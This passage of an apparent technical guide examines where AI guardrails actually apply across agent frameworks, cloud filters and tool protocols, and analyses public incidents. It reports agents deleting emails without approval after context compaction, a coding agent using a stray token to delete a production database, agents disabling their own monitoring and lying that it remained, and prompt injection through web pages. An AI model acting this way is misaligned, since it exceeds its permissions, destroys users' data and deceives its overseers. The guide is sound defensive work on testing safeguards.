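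These exclusions can be sensible, but the homework company shouldn't exclude tool results, because that would leave the web pages from its searches unchecked. Some filters ignore the exclusions, so the engineer also needs to check whether the filter in use applies them. Otherwise, a team could think LiteLLM is keeping tool results from an outside filtering service when it is sending them.

Upgrades can also change what a filter checks. LiteLLM's filters have checked the main system prompt in requests that use Anthropic's format only since version 1.103.0. Two installations with identical configuration files can therefore check different text if they run different versions.

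### A chain of three agents

OpenAI's Agents SDK is an orchestration framework for products with several agents, each of which is a model with its own instructions and tools. One agent can hand a conversation to another. Developers can attach guardrails to an agent or to a tool. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* sets out where each kind runs:

- An input guardrail runs only if its agent is first in the chain.
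- An output guardrail runs only if its agent produces the final output.
- A tool guardrail runs only on the function tools that have it attached.

Suppose the homework company splits its helper into three agents. The first sorts questions by subject, the second does research and the third writes the answer:

student → sorting agent → research agent → tutor agent → student

The company attaches an input guardrail and an output guardrail to every agent, six in total. The research agent uses a web search hosted by OpenAI and a function the company wrote to save notes. The company attaches a tool guardrail to that function.

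| Step | Checked? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The student's question reaches the sorting agent | Yes | The sorting agent is first, so its input guardrail runs |
| The sorting agent passes the question to the research agent | **No** | The sorting agent isn't last and the research agent isn't first |
| The research agent sends a query to the web search | **No** | Hosted tools don't use tool guardrails |
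| The search results return | **No** | Hosted tools don't use tool guardrails |
| The research agent saves a note | Yes | The company's function has a tool guardrail |
| The research agent passes its findings to the tutor agent | **No** | The research agent isn't last and the tutor agent isn't first |
| The tutor agent's answer goes to the student | Yes | The tutor agent is last, so its output guardrail runs |

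Four of the six agent guardrails never run on this path, although someone reading the code would see a check before and after every agent.

OpenAI's design is reasonable for a chatbot because it checks what the user sends and receives, and checking every step would add cost and delay. It is less suitable when agents can act. If a web page contains hostile instructions, the research agent reads them unchecked, and the final check comes after any action the agent takes in response.

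The path can also change from one question to the next. If the sorting agent answers a simple question itself, it becomes the last agent and its output guardrail runs. If only the tutor agent had an output guardrail, that answer would reach the student unchecked. Every agent that can end a conversation therefore needs its own output guardrail.

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, tool guardrails also don't apply to three built-in tools, which control a computer, run shell commands and edit files. These tools can do much more damage than a function that saves notes. Codex has an automatic reviewer for risky actions, but applications built with the Agents SDK don't inherit it.

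For actions with consequences, OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool. In the SDK, for example, the developer marks a tool as needing human approval, and the run pauses before the tool acts, even if the call comes from an agent deep in the chain.

OpenAI's approval sample prints "Approval required" and then approves every pending action itself. This keeps the demonstration short, but a team that copied the code would log approval messages for actions that no person had approved.

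A sample in OpenAI's *Guardrails* has its condition reversed. It uses a model to check whether a message is a request for help with maths homework, and blocks the message if it isn't. The rest of the sample is written to block homework requests, and OpenAI's other guide has the correct condition. A copied version would run on every request and block the wrong ones.

### Checks that run in parallel

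By default, an input guardrail in OpenAI's Agents SDK runs at the same time as the agent. This saves time, but OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the guardrail blocks the request.

Suppose the check takes 900 milliseconds and the agent calls a tool after 600. The tool then has 300 milliseconds to act before the check stops the run. A web search in that time wastes a little money, but an email to a student's parents may already have been sent. In both cases, the student sees a blocked request and the log records that the guardrail worked.

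Developers can set "runInParallel" to false, which makes the agent wait for the check. The homework company could use this setting for agents that can send messages or change records and keep the faster default for agents that only answer questions.

LiteLLM has a parallel mode too, but it withholds the model's answer until the check finishes. This protects the student from a harmful answer but doesn't reliably protect data sent to the model because, according to LiteLLM, the request may leave before the filter edits it. If the homework company uses a filter to remove students' phone numbers, it should choose the mode that runs the filter before the model call.

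### Agents on Microsoft Foundry

An agent built in Microsoft Foundry's agent service can either inherit the model's guardrail or replace it. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* gives different defaults for Foundry's "hosted agents", which run the developer's own packaged code.

| Set-up | Guardrail on the agent |
|---|---|
| Agent with its own guardrail | The agent's, which fully replaces the model's |
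| Agent with no guardrail assigned | The one on the model deployment |
| Hosted agent without the "rai_config" setting | None |
| Hosted agent with "rai_config" but no policy named | Microsoft's default |
| Hosted agent with a policy named in "rai_config" | The named policy |

A hosted agent's prompts and responses have no guardrail until somebody adds the setting, even if the model it calls has its own filter. A developer who has learned that agents inherit the model's guardrail could easily expect a hosted agent to inherit it too. The developer can check by retrieving the agent's definition through Microsoft's API and seeing which policy it specifies.

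Giving an agent its own guardrail can remove protection. Microsoft describes a model with a violence check on its input and output, used by an agent whose own guardrail checks for violence only in the user's messages and the final answer. Foundry then doesn't scan tool calls or tool responses for violence. Although the model writes the tool calls, its guardrail doesn't check them because the agent's guardrail has replaced it.

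Foundry can scan tool calls and tool responses if the developer adds controls for both. This feature is still in preview. For the homework helper, the tool-response control would scan the web pages that the search returns.

Microsoft's severity labels make it harder to choose a threshold. Microsoft calls "Low" the least restrictive setting, although it flags content of low severity and above, and calls "High" the most restrictive, although it flags only the most severe content. The labels are reversed, because a filter that starts at low severity blocks more. An engineer who trusted them and wanted the strictest protection for thirteen-year-olds would choose "High", the setting that blocks the least.

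Some controls also have no effect on agents. For example, Foundry has a preview check for groundedness, which tests whether an answer is supported by its sources. A developer can add this check to a guardrail and assign the guardrail to an agent, but Foundry runs the check only on models.

A support case from December 2025 shows why the engineer should test through the agent itself. In *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (2025) describes setting a filter to block input and output of medium severity and attaching it to the GPT-4.1 deployment that an agent used in the older, Classic version of Foundry. Klymok tried to trigger every category, both in the playground and through the API, but the agent kept answering normally.

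A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter worked in the "Try it out" interface but not when an agent called the same model. The moderator said other users had reported similar problems, and suggested using the newer version of Foundry or calling Azure AI Content Safety separately.

This is one user's report, and Klymok didn't mention any test in which the filter worked. The suggestion that it worked outside the agent came from the moderator, who gave no test results and wrote only that the agent path "may not be enforcing" the filter. The thread doesn't establish the cause or how many customers were affected. But if the moderator was right, an engineer who tested the filter on its own screen would have had good reason to think it worked, even though it wasn't protecting the agent.

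### Instructions lost when context is shortened

Models can accept only a limited amount of context. When a long session approaches the limit, many agent frameworks ask a model to summarise the session and then continue from the summary, a process called compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the agent may stop following it, even though nobody has withdrawn it.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until instructed. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. It deleted nothing before context compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the researchers sent a short message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions.

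The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 in which the agent deleted emails. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Keeping a rule in the context helps, but the agent can still break it. A delete tool that required approval would have protected the emails in every session, whatever the summary contained.

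Where a rule is placed matters a great deal. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule while it was in the full context, but after one compaction they broke the rules in 30% of trials. Chen then tried the same rules in different places with three of the models:

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
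|---|---|
| System message, which the framework preserved | 0 percentage points |
| User's standing instruction | 50 percentage points |
| Stored memory | 45 percentage points |
| Tool output | 33 percentage points |

The homework company should therefore include the student's age, thirteen, in a system prompt that it sends with every call. If the app mentions the age only in the first chat message, it could be lost during a long revision session.

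Chen also compared organisations' own rules with widely shared safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for the organisations' rules but by only 6 for the norms, which models often follow because of their training. A model may therefore pass a test that uses an obviously dangerous request even if compaction has removed the organisation's own rules. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary products.

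*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger models on long tasks. In one task, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. About one rule was missing at the first compaction and nearly two at the tenth, because each new summary drew on an earlier one. The models had been explicitly told to include constraints that should persist.

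The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions and found 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Wang and colleagues found a much lower average: summaries kept only 17% of the rules. They mostly used smaller models and inserted a single rule into a very long context, often assembled from unrelated conversations. The higher figure is probably closer to what a company using a strong coding agent would see, though losing even one instruction in five is serious if the lost instruction protected children.

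Ordinary quality measures may not reveal the loss. Task scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when the researchers triggered compaction earlier. However, the missing rules don't explain this study's cheating, which began before the first compaction. The large gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that newer models may write better summaries.

Developers can store the rules separately and add them back after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, this brought violations back to 0% and added about 47 tokens (short pieces of text) to the context. Wang and colleagues used a similar method and kept more than 90% of the rules. The homework company can check its framework by forcing a compaction during a test and reading the context the model receives next.

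### What tool servers and host applications check

The homework company might connect its agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this purpose. A tool server offers the tools. The host application, here the homework helper, connects to the server and calls a tool when the model asks for it. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), divides the checks between them:

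| The tool server must | The host application should |
|---|---|
| Validate the inputs | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations |
| Control who has access | Show the user the inputs before sending them |
| Limit how often callers use a tool | Validate the results |
| Sanitise the outputs | Make clear which tools the model can use |

In technical standards, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a strong recommendation. This part of the specification uses "should" for human approval, so it only recommends it. The general principles of the Model Context Protocol (2025) require hosts to obtain explicit consent before calling any tool, but they also state that the protocol can't enforce this. A host that never asks for consent can connect to the same server and call the same tools, so using the protocol is not evidence that a person approves tool calls.

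A gateway doesn't fill this gap. If it sits between the framework and the model, it can check a tool's result when the framework sends that result to the model, but the tool has already acted by then.

Tool servers can attach labels called annotations to their tools, including one for tools that only read data and one for tools that may destroy something. A host might skip the confirmation screen for a tool labelled read-only. But the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) point out in a blog post that a server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway. They tell developers to use sandboxes or network controls when they need a guarantee.

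If a tool has no annotations, hosts are supposed to treat it as able to change and destroy things. The maintainers report that many servers provide no annotations and that hosts vary in how strictly they follow this rule. Most hosts treat a server as trusted once it is installed and don't distinguish any further. The engineer has to find out how the homework helper's framework handles a tool without annotations.

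The risk also depends on which tools an agent can combine. A tool that reads students' messages and a tool that fetches web pages may each be harmless alone. But if an agent has both and can also send email, instructions on a malicious web page could lead it to email the messages to a stranger. The company can't identify this risk from the annotation on any one tool, so it has to review each agent's tools together.

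That review can go out of date. MCP allows a server to change its list of tools, and recommends that it notify hosts that have subscribed to such changes. The list can also depend on the caller's credentials, so an engineer with an administrator's account may see different tools from those the live app can use. Two servers can also offer tools with the same name, such as "search". If the homework company's permission rule identifies a tool only by name, the rule could also apply to an unreviewed tool on a newly added server. The specification suggests adding a server identifier to each tool's name, and the company's permission rules should include that identifier too.

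## Incidents in which a safeguard was not where people thought

Most of the faults described so far come from documentation, code and tests. Public incidents show what can happen when people rely on a missing safeguard in a live product. Reports of these incidents need careful reading because they usually focus on the harm and leave out what people believed beforehand.

### How to read an incident report

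A reader needs to find out five things about each incident:

1. who believed that a safeguard was active, and which one
2. what shows that they believed it
3. where the safeguard really was
4. how the gap came to light
5. what changed afterwards

Evidence of what people believed is usually the hardest to find. The best evidence is something a person said or wrote before the incident, when there was no harm to explain away. People's actions can be nearly as good, as with PayPal's certificate settings. Statements made afterwards may be true but deserve more caution, because a company accused of carelessness looks better if somebody misled it.

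A harmful output doesn't prove that anyone was mistaken about which safeguards were active. The safeguard may have run and missed the content, or the company may have known that it had no safeguard.

Summaries of incidents can also be wrong about the safeguards. The OECD's AI incident monitor publishes AI-generated summaries. One of them, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), states that the agent deleted "all backups". The hosting provider later recovered the data, so someone who read only the summary would wrongly believe that no copy had survived.

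### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma, a plush bear made by FoloToy, uses a model from OpenAI to talk to children. The American consumer group PIRG examined Kumma and three other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). According to Combs (2025), Kumma explained in detail how to light a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes.

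The day after PIRG published its findings, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to the news report *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling Kumma, though Checkbook's *Unsafe Toys* reports that the company suspended all sales. FoloToy then ran an internal safety audit and changed the toy. By December 2025 Kumma was on sale again, and PIRG found that it no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual kinks.

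The harm is well documented, but these accounts don't establish what FoloToy believed. The company may have assumed that OpenAI's model came with protections suited to small children. It may have written a system prompt that worked at first but stopped working in long conversations, or it may have known that the toy had few safeguards and sold it anyway. Only the first is clearly a mistake about which safeguards were active.

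PIRG's later tests fit the second explanation better. PIRG found that toy companies were adding some guardrails to make their toys more suitable for children than ordinary ChatGPT, but that the guardrails varied in effectiveness. At least in the toys that had guardrails, the problem was how well active safeguards performed.

The timing of the suspension suggests that PIRG's report, not OpenAI's own monitoring, prompted it. A toy company that counted on OpenAI to notice such conversations would have been relying on a safeguard that took effect only after PIRG published its results.

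### A scripted chatbot that began to write its own answers

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa that taught people how to prevent eating disorders. Its designers had written the answers in advance. One designer told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2023), that they knew AI wasn't ready for these users. The script was a strong safeguard because a chatbot limited to approved sentences can't invent diet advice.

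In 2022 Cass, the company that supplied Tessa's technology, added what it called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI and allowed Tessa to generate answers that no specialist had read.

In 2023, before the failure, a NEDA spokesperson still described Tessa to the news site Motherboard as "a rule-based, guided conversation" that followed predetermined pathways. The AI Incident Database preserves the article. The statement is unusually good evidence of a false belief. NEDA was defending Tessa and had a motive to make it sound safe, but it had little to gain from a specific technical claim that any user could disprove.

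The spokesperson also cited a trial with 700 women that ran from November 2021 into 2023, in which 375 rated Tessa 100% helpful. The upgrade took place during the trial, so some of the women may have used a different version from the others. The helpfulness ratings also couldn't show whether the answers were still scripted, since users might well prefer a chatbot that answers their actual question.

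Testers then found Tessa recommending weight loss, calorie counting and body-fat measurement, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). Futurism reports that it advised people to cut up to 1,000 calories a day. NEDA at first issued a statement dismissing an advocate's account of the problem, then deleted it when evidence supported the advocate. Morris (2023) reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* that NEDA had taken Tessa offline by May 31.

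NEDA and Cass disagreed about who was responsible. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said the charity was "never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Michiel Rauws, who founded and ran Cass, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Both statements could be true, since a contract can allow a supplier to upgrade its product without notifying the customer each time.

Thompson also argued that the specialists would never have scripted such advice. This is indirect evidence that the new feature wrote it, though a record of which part of the software produced each answer would be stronger evidence. Either way, NEDA's description of Tessa was out of date when the spokesperson gave it. Rereading the approved script would not have revealed the problem, because the new answers weren't in it.

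### Image restrictions that left out the Grok app

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it through a separate app and website or on Musk's social network, X, where they can address the Grok account in a post or open the chatbot directly.

In early January 2026, Grok drew widespread condemnation for producing images of undressed women and children. On January 9, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers for most purposes. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone app still let people without a subscription generate images.

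On January 14, X's safety team announced further restrictions. Peters, in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*, reproduces the statement, which gave each restriction a different scope:

| Restriction | Where it applied | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| No editing of real people into revealing clothing | Grok account | All users |
| No image creation or editing without a subscription | Grok account | Users who didn't pay |
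| No generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing | Grok account and Grok in X | Users in places where such images are illegal |

None of the three restrictions applied to the standalone app. That evening, reporters at The Verge used a free account on the app to generate revealing images of a person in a bikini. Matthews (2026) reported the next day that X's statement didn't mention the separate Grok website either. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, found that the website would still produce photorealistic nudity and put a person from an uploaded photo in a bikini.

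Musk blamed "user requests" and occasional "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts. Hacking is a poor explanation for the images the app produced, because The Verge's reporters found it relatively easy to get revealing ones.

It is less clear who held a false belief. X had stated where its restrictions applied, and the tests of the app don't show that the statement was false. But people could easily leave out the limits when they repeated it. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) opened by reporting that X had placed new restrictions on "its AI chatbot Grok". Peters treated the results from the app as evidence against X's claims, although those claims covered only Grok on X.

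The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, told MPs on the same day that he had heard X was acting to comply fully with UK law, adding, "If so, that is welcome". According to the BBC, his spokesperson said the government's response was based on media reports. The tests of the app matter more for Starmer's remark about compliance than for X's own statement, because Britain was about to make it a crime to create intimate deepfakes without consent, and restrictions on X would not affect images that people made in the app.

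The UK communications regulator had opened an investigation by then. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it in October.

### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat can answer questions using a worker's emails and files. An administrator can create a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that prevents Copilot from using items with a given label, such as "Confidential". Early in 2026, Copilot was summarising some labelled emails despite such rules.

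Customers first reported the fault on January 21, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft's advisory of February 3 attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders didn't appear to be affected. By February 10 a fix was on its way to customers.

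The customers' complaints are good evidence that they expected the rule to cover those folders, and Microsoft agreed that it should have. The rule's settings would not have shown them the problem. The Office 365 IT Pros writer, a specialist in the product, worked in one of the affected organisations and didn't notice the fault until a reader mentioned it. After the fix, the writer sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content.

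Microsoft's public reply was more reassuring than its advisory. In *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*, McMahon quotes a spokesperson as saying that "our access controls and data protection policies remained intact". This is accurate if it means the rules were still in place and no one gained access to another person's mailbox. But Copilot did not apply the DLP rule to the emails in question, so the rule was not active for them. An administrator who read only the spokesperson's statement could conclude that the rule had worked throughout.

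The harm was probably smaller than some reports suggested. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), another AI-generated summary, describes "privacy breaches". Microsoft said Copilot had shown people only information they already had permission to see, and they had written the emails themselves. England's National Health Service, whose support site carried a notice about the fault, said patient information had not been exposed. Organisations could still object that Microsoft had not kept this material out of Copilot as they had instructed.

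Office 365 IT Pros asked whether the fault had always existed or an update had introduced it. The answer affects how to classify the error. If the fault had always existed, the rule never covered the two folders. If an update introduced it, customers who had tested the rule earlier could have been right at the time to believe that it covered them.

Even a working rule has limits that an administrator could miss. In April 2026, Microsoft documented these:

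- It covered emails sent on or after January 1, 2025, but not older ones.
- It didn't cover calendar invitations.
- It covered stored files only in SharePoint Online and OneDrive for Business, two of Microsoft's storage services.
- It didn't scan files that users uploaded directly into a prompt.
- A change to the rule could take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

A confidential email from 2024 would therefore have been open to Copilot by design. The documentation also refers to emails "sent" since 2025 and doesn't mention drafts, although Microsoft treated the exposure of drafts as part of the fault.

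Coverage has since been expanding. Microsoft planned to apply such rules to labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever people store them, including on their own computers, according to itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026). Customers did not have to change their rules, so an administrator's settings would look the same before and after the rollout. Only a dated record could show which files a rule covered at the time of an incident.

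### A database deleted through a hosting provider's API

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies and kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion of PocketOS's data to April 24, 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

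An AI agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. The agent searched the computer for an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single volumeDelete command for the volume, which held the live database.

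The deletion took nine seconds. Crane restored PocketOS from a three-month-old backup, so rental companies had no record of the bookings of customers arriving on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Several beliefs about safeguards turned out to be wrong, and they belonged to different people.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and wrote that "we had no idea" it could also delete storage. Crane wrote this after the loss, but Crane's conduct supports it, because a company is unlikely to leave a token in an ordinary file if it knows the token can destroy its database.

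Crane also claimed that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by environment or resource. Railway disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab lists tokens that a customer can restrict to a single workspace, project or environment. PocketOS had an account-wide token, the most powerful kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Crane's complaint was partly right, because none of the three ordinary kinds of token on that list is limited to a single task such as managing domains.

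Users who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Deletions through the API took effect immediately, with no confirmation step. A Railway representative confirmed this difference in a reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. An engineer who had deleted and restored a volume in the dashboard would have had good reason to expect the same protection from the API.

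Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, seems to have been surprised. Crane quotes him as replying, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves. Abdelwahab mentions such tests for Railway's own AI agent. If Cooper meant those, they wouldn't have covered another company's agent that called the API directly. Crane was in dispute with Railway, but his quotation is one of the few in these cases that shows a supplier's first reaction.

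Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deleted its backups. Crane realized the importance of this after the deletion and wrongly concluded that the recent data was gone. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered the database and that PocketOS got all its data back, but doesn't say which copy Railway used. For more than 30 hours, then, Crane made the opposite mistake, believing that no safeguard was left when one was.

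Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, but these were only instructions to the model. One rule the agent later quoted prohibited destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history. The agent had used a different kind of command, so a model could have followed the rule's wording exactly and still deleted the volume. Crane also cited Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that "can stop" destructive actions, but his post doesn't establish whether these were switched on.

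Crane presents the agent's written "confession" as an admission that it broke these rules. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to a question and may have given a plausible but inaccurate explanation. The record of the API call is much better evidence. Crane's broader point, that the API has to enforce such limits, holds without the confession.

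Railway changed the API within days. According to its May 1 changelog (Railway, 2026), volumes deleted through the API now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer what each token can do. Abdelwahab's claim that the issue "can't happen moving forward" is too confident. The undo period helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, and an agent with an account-wide token can still interrupt a live service.

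### What the cases have in common

The table sorts the cases by the five errors and separates the beliefs in the PocketOS case because they are of different types.

| Case | Mistaken belief | Evidence that someone held it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma | None established | None | Can't be classified |
| Tessa | The answers were still scripted | NEDA's statement before the failure | Wrong persistence |
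| Grok | The restrictions covered Grok everywhere | Wording of news coverage | Wrong scope |
| Copilot | The rule covered Sent Items and Drafts | Customers' complaints | Wrong scope, or wrong persistence if an update caused the fault |
| PocketOS: token | The token could only manage domains | Crane's later statement and storage of the token | Wrong existence |
| PocketOS: undo period | Railway's protections would prevent such a deletion | Cooper's reply, as Crane quotes it | Wrong scope |
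| PocketOS: backups | Volume backups would survive the loss of the volume | Implied by Crane's later complaint | Wrong place |

Some of these classifications are debatable. One could call the PocketOS token an error of scope, since Railway did offer narrower tokens. The table leaves out the agent's safety rules because they were present, and the mistake was expecting instructions to work as a barrier.

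None of the cases is a clear example of wrong state, but a safeguard's state can change while a system is running. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one then falsely told its user the monitor was still in place.

Wrong scope appears most often in the table, but it may not be the most common error. The table covers only a handful of cases with unusually full public records. The Foundry support case would be a candidate for the table if anyone had established its cause. Journalists are also more likely to cover a famous company or a dramatic loss than a filter that was off for a month without hurting anyone.

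Outsiders or customers found the gap in every case: a consumer group, people testing a chatbot, reporters, office workers and a founder whose database had vanished. A supplier that finds a gap first can usually fix it without publicity, and the incident never enters a sample like this. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often suppliers find such gaps themselves.

The cases show that these errors happen in real products at both large and small companies, and that careful customers can make them. NEDA had a script that specialists had approved, and Microsoft's customers had configured their rules correctly, but neither could have found the gap by checking their own work. The cases can't show how often such errors occur or which layer is most prone to them, because nobody knows how many similar systems had the safeguards their owners expected.

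## Testing which safeguards are active on each request path

NEDA might have found Tessa's unscripted answers by sending the chatbot questions and comparing the replies with the script. Similarly, the homework company needs to send test requests through the product and record which layer acts on each one, because reading its settings isn't enough.

The test has six steps:

1. List the request paths the product can use.
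2. For each path, write down which safeguard should act on each test item.
3. Send items that the safeguard is already known to catch.
4. Read the signal in the response that identifies the layer.
5. In a test environment, switch off one layer at a time and send the items again.
6. Repeat the test after every change.

The engineer should write down the predictions before sending any test requests, because a surprising result is easy to explain away afterwards. For example, if a forbidden word gets through in a search result, someone may decide the filter was never meant to check search results.

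The engineer has to switch layers off because a request blocked by one filter never reaches the filters behind it. If the gateway blocks a question, for example, the hosting platform's filter goes untested. Assigning a guardrail in Foundry changes a model's behaviour immediately, so Microsoft advises using a non-production model or agent for tests. After the engineer switches everything back on, the company should repeat the first test in case a filter is still off.

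### Why refusal text is poor evidence

In the earlier calculation, one refusal raised the engineer's confidence in the filter from 50% to only 52%, and the wording of the refusal adds little evidence. In an example from AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a user asks for heavy metal songs and receives the reply "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music." The customer wrote that sentence in the guardrail's settings, though it reads like a model's refusal. The model never processed the question, and the response records zero input and output tokens.

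A guardrail can also act without a visible refusal. Bedrock can replace a person's name with a placeholder and return the rest of the answer. It gives the same stop reason for this as for a block, so the engineer has to turn on tracing to tell the two apart.

According to Anthropic, Claude's API can turn down a request in three ways. If a classifier refuses the request, the API returns status 200 with the stop reason "refusal". If the input fails validation, the API returns a 400 error. If the model itself declines, the response is ordinary text. In a batch of requests, a classifier's refusal counts as a "succeeded" result.

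If the company has set up a fallback, another Claude model may answer after a classifier triggers a refusal, so the student sees a normal reply. The engineer should turn the fallback off during the test or record which model answered.

### The signals to read

Machine-readable signals are better evidence because a filter's signal is separate from the text of the answer. The table lists them as the suppliers documented them, mostly in late 2026:

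| Service | A filter blocked the text | A filter ran and allowed the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model on Azure | Prompt: status 400, code "content_filter". Answer: status 200, finish reason "content_filter" | A severity rating for each category, with "filtered" as false |
| Gemini, generateContent | "blockReason" in the prompt feedback, or finish reason "SAFETY" | Safety ratings, unless the filter is Off |
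| Gemini, Interactions API | Status 400 and a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak" | None listed |
| Amazon Bedrock | "guardrail_intervened" or "INTERVENED", with details in the trace | "NONE" as the guardrail action in InvokeModel calls |
| Claude | Status 200, stop reason "refusal" and a policy category | None listed |

The engineer can get the signals in the last column with a harmless question. On Azure, a severity of "safe" for violence shows that the violence classifier ran. Microsoft returns these ratings in the stable API version of February 2024 and in preview versions since June 2023. If the homework company's code uses an older version, a passed check and a missing check may look the same.

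A rating doesn't show that the filter can block anything. Microsoft can return ratings for filters that the customer has set not to block, and Bedrock has a similar detect mode. When Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, tried that mode, the model answered and the trace recorded a match. The engineer therefore needs at least one test item that the filter stops to confirm that it blocks.

Azure also signals when a filter did not run, using "content_filter_error" in its error object. The app should treat that error as a third result, separate from "passed" and "blocked".

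Google Cloud's guide to Gemini gives conflicting defaults for the safety filter. Its instructions for direct web requests mark a medium threshold as the default, but another part of the guide gives Off as the default for newer models. Sending a harmless question can show which applies. A response without safety ratings suggests that the filter is off, but ratings don't prove that it is blocking anything, because the "Block none" setting returns them too.

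Some signals identify the layer that blocked a request. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists separate codes for a word on a blocklist, for prohibited content and for Model Armor, a separate Google screening service. But the gateway AISIX returns an error of type "content_filter" when its filter blocks a question, and Azure returns the code "content_filter" when its own filter does. A dashboard that searched for that phrase would count blocks from both layers together, although AISIX uses status 422 and Azure uses 400.

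The signals can change when a company updates its code. According to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*, Google now uses the Interactions API in all its documentation, but the older generateContent still works. A company that switches from generateContent to the Interactions API has to rewrite its monitoring. According to Google, the new interface also uses the code "safety" whether it blocked the question or the answer, so the engineer can no longer tell from the code which was blocked, as they could with generateContent.

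When answers are streamed, the test program has to keep the whole stream. Gemini sends its prompt feedback only in the first piece, while Bedrock's InvokeModel interface sends its trace only in the last. Portkey sends the results of its output checks even later, after the marker that normally ends the stream, so a program that stops reading at the marker never receives them. A test should count missing results as a failure, but a sample function in Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* counts them as a pass, even though its own comment reads "No results means guardrails didn't run".

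Bedrock's trace can also show how much of the text the guardrail checked. In the heavy metal example, it checked 39 of 72 characters. Those 39 were the user's request, and the other 33 were an instruction the developer had left outside the check. A count like this would expose a tagging mistake that a signal showing only that the guardrail ran would not.

The trace can include the guardrail's version and whether it was applied by the request, the account or the organisation. AWS's *AppliedGuardrailDetails* defines these fields, and *GuardrailAssessment* includes them in the record of a Converse call. The version matters because Bedrock's test window uses the working draft by default. According to AWS's *Test your guardrail*, changes to the draft don't reach an application until it uses the new version. An engineer could therefore fix a filter and see it work in the test window while the app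 still runs the old version.

A gateway could still drop or alter any of these fields, a weakness that signed evidence of a check would address.

### A harmless test with an invented word

The homework company can test its filters without sending anything dangerous. The engineer makes up a word, say "zorvintle", adds it to every filter that uses a blocklist, and sends it down every path. No model has learned to refuse the word, so a blocked request points to a filter. Students are unlikely to type it, so it can also stay on the blocklists in the live product.

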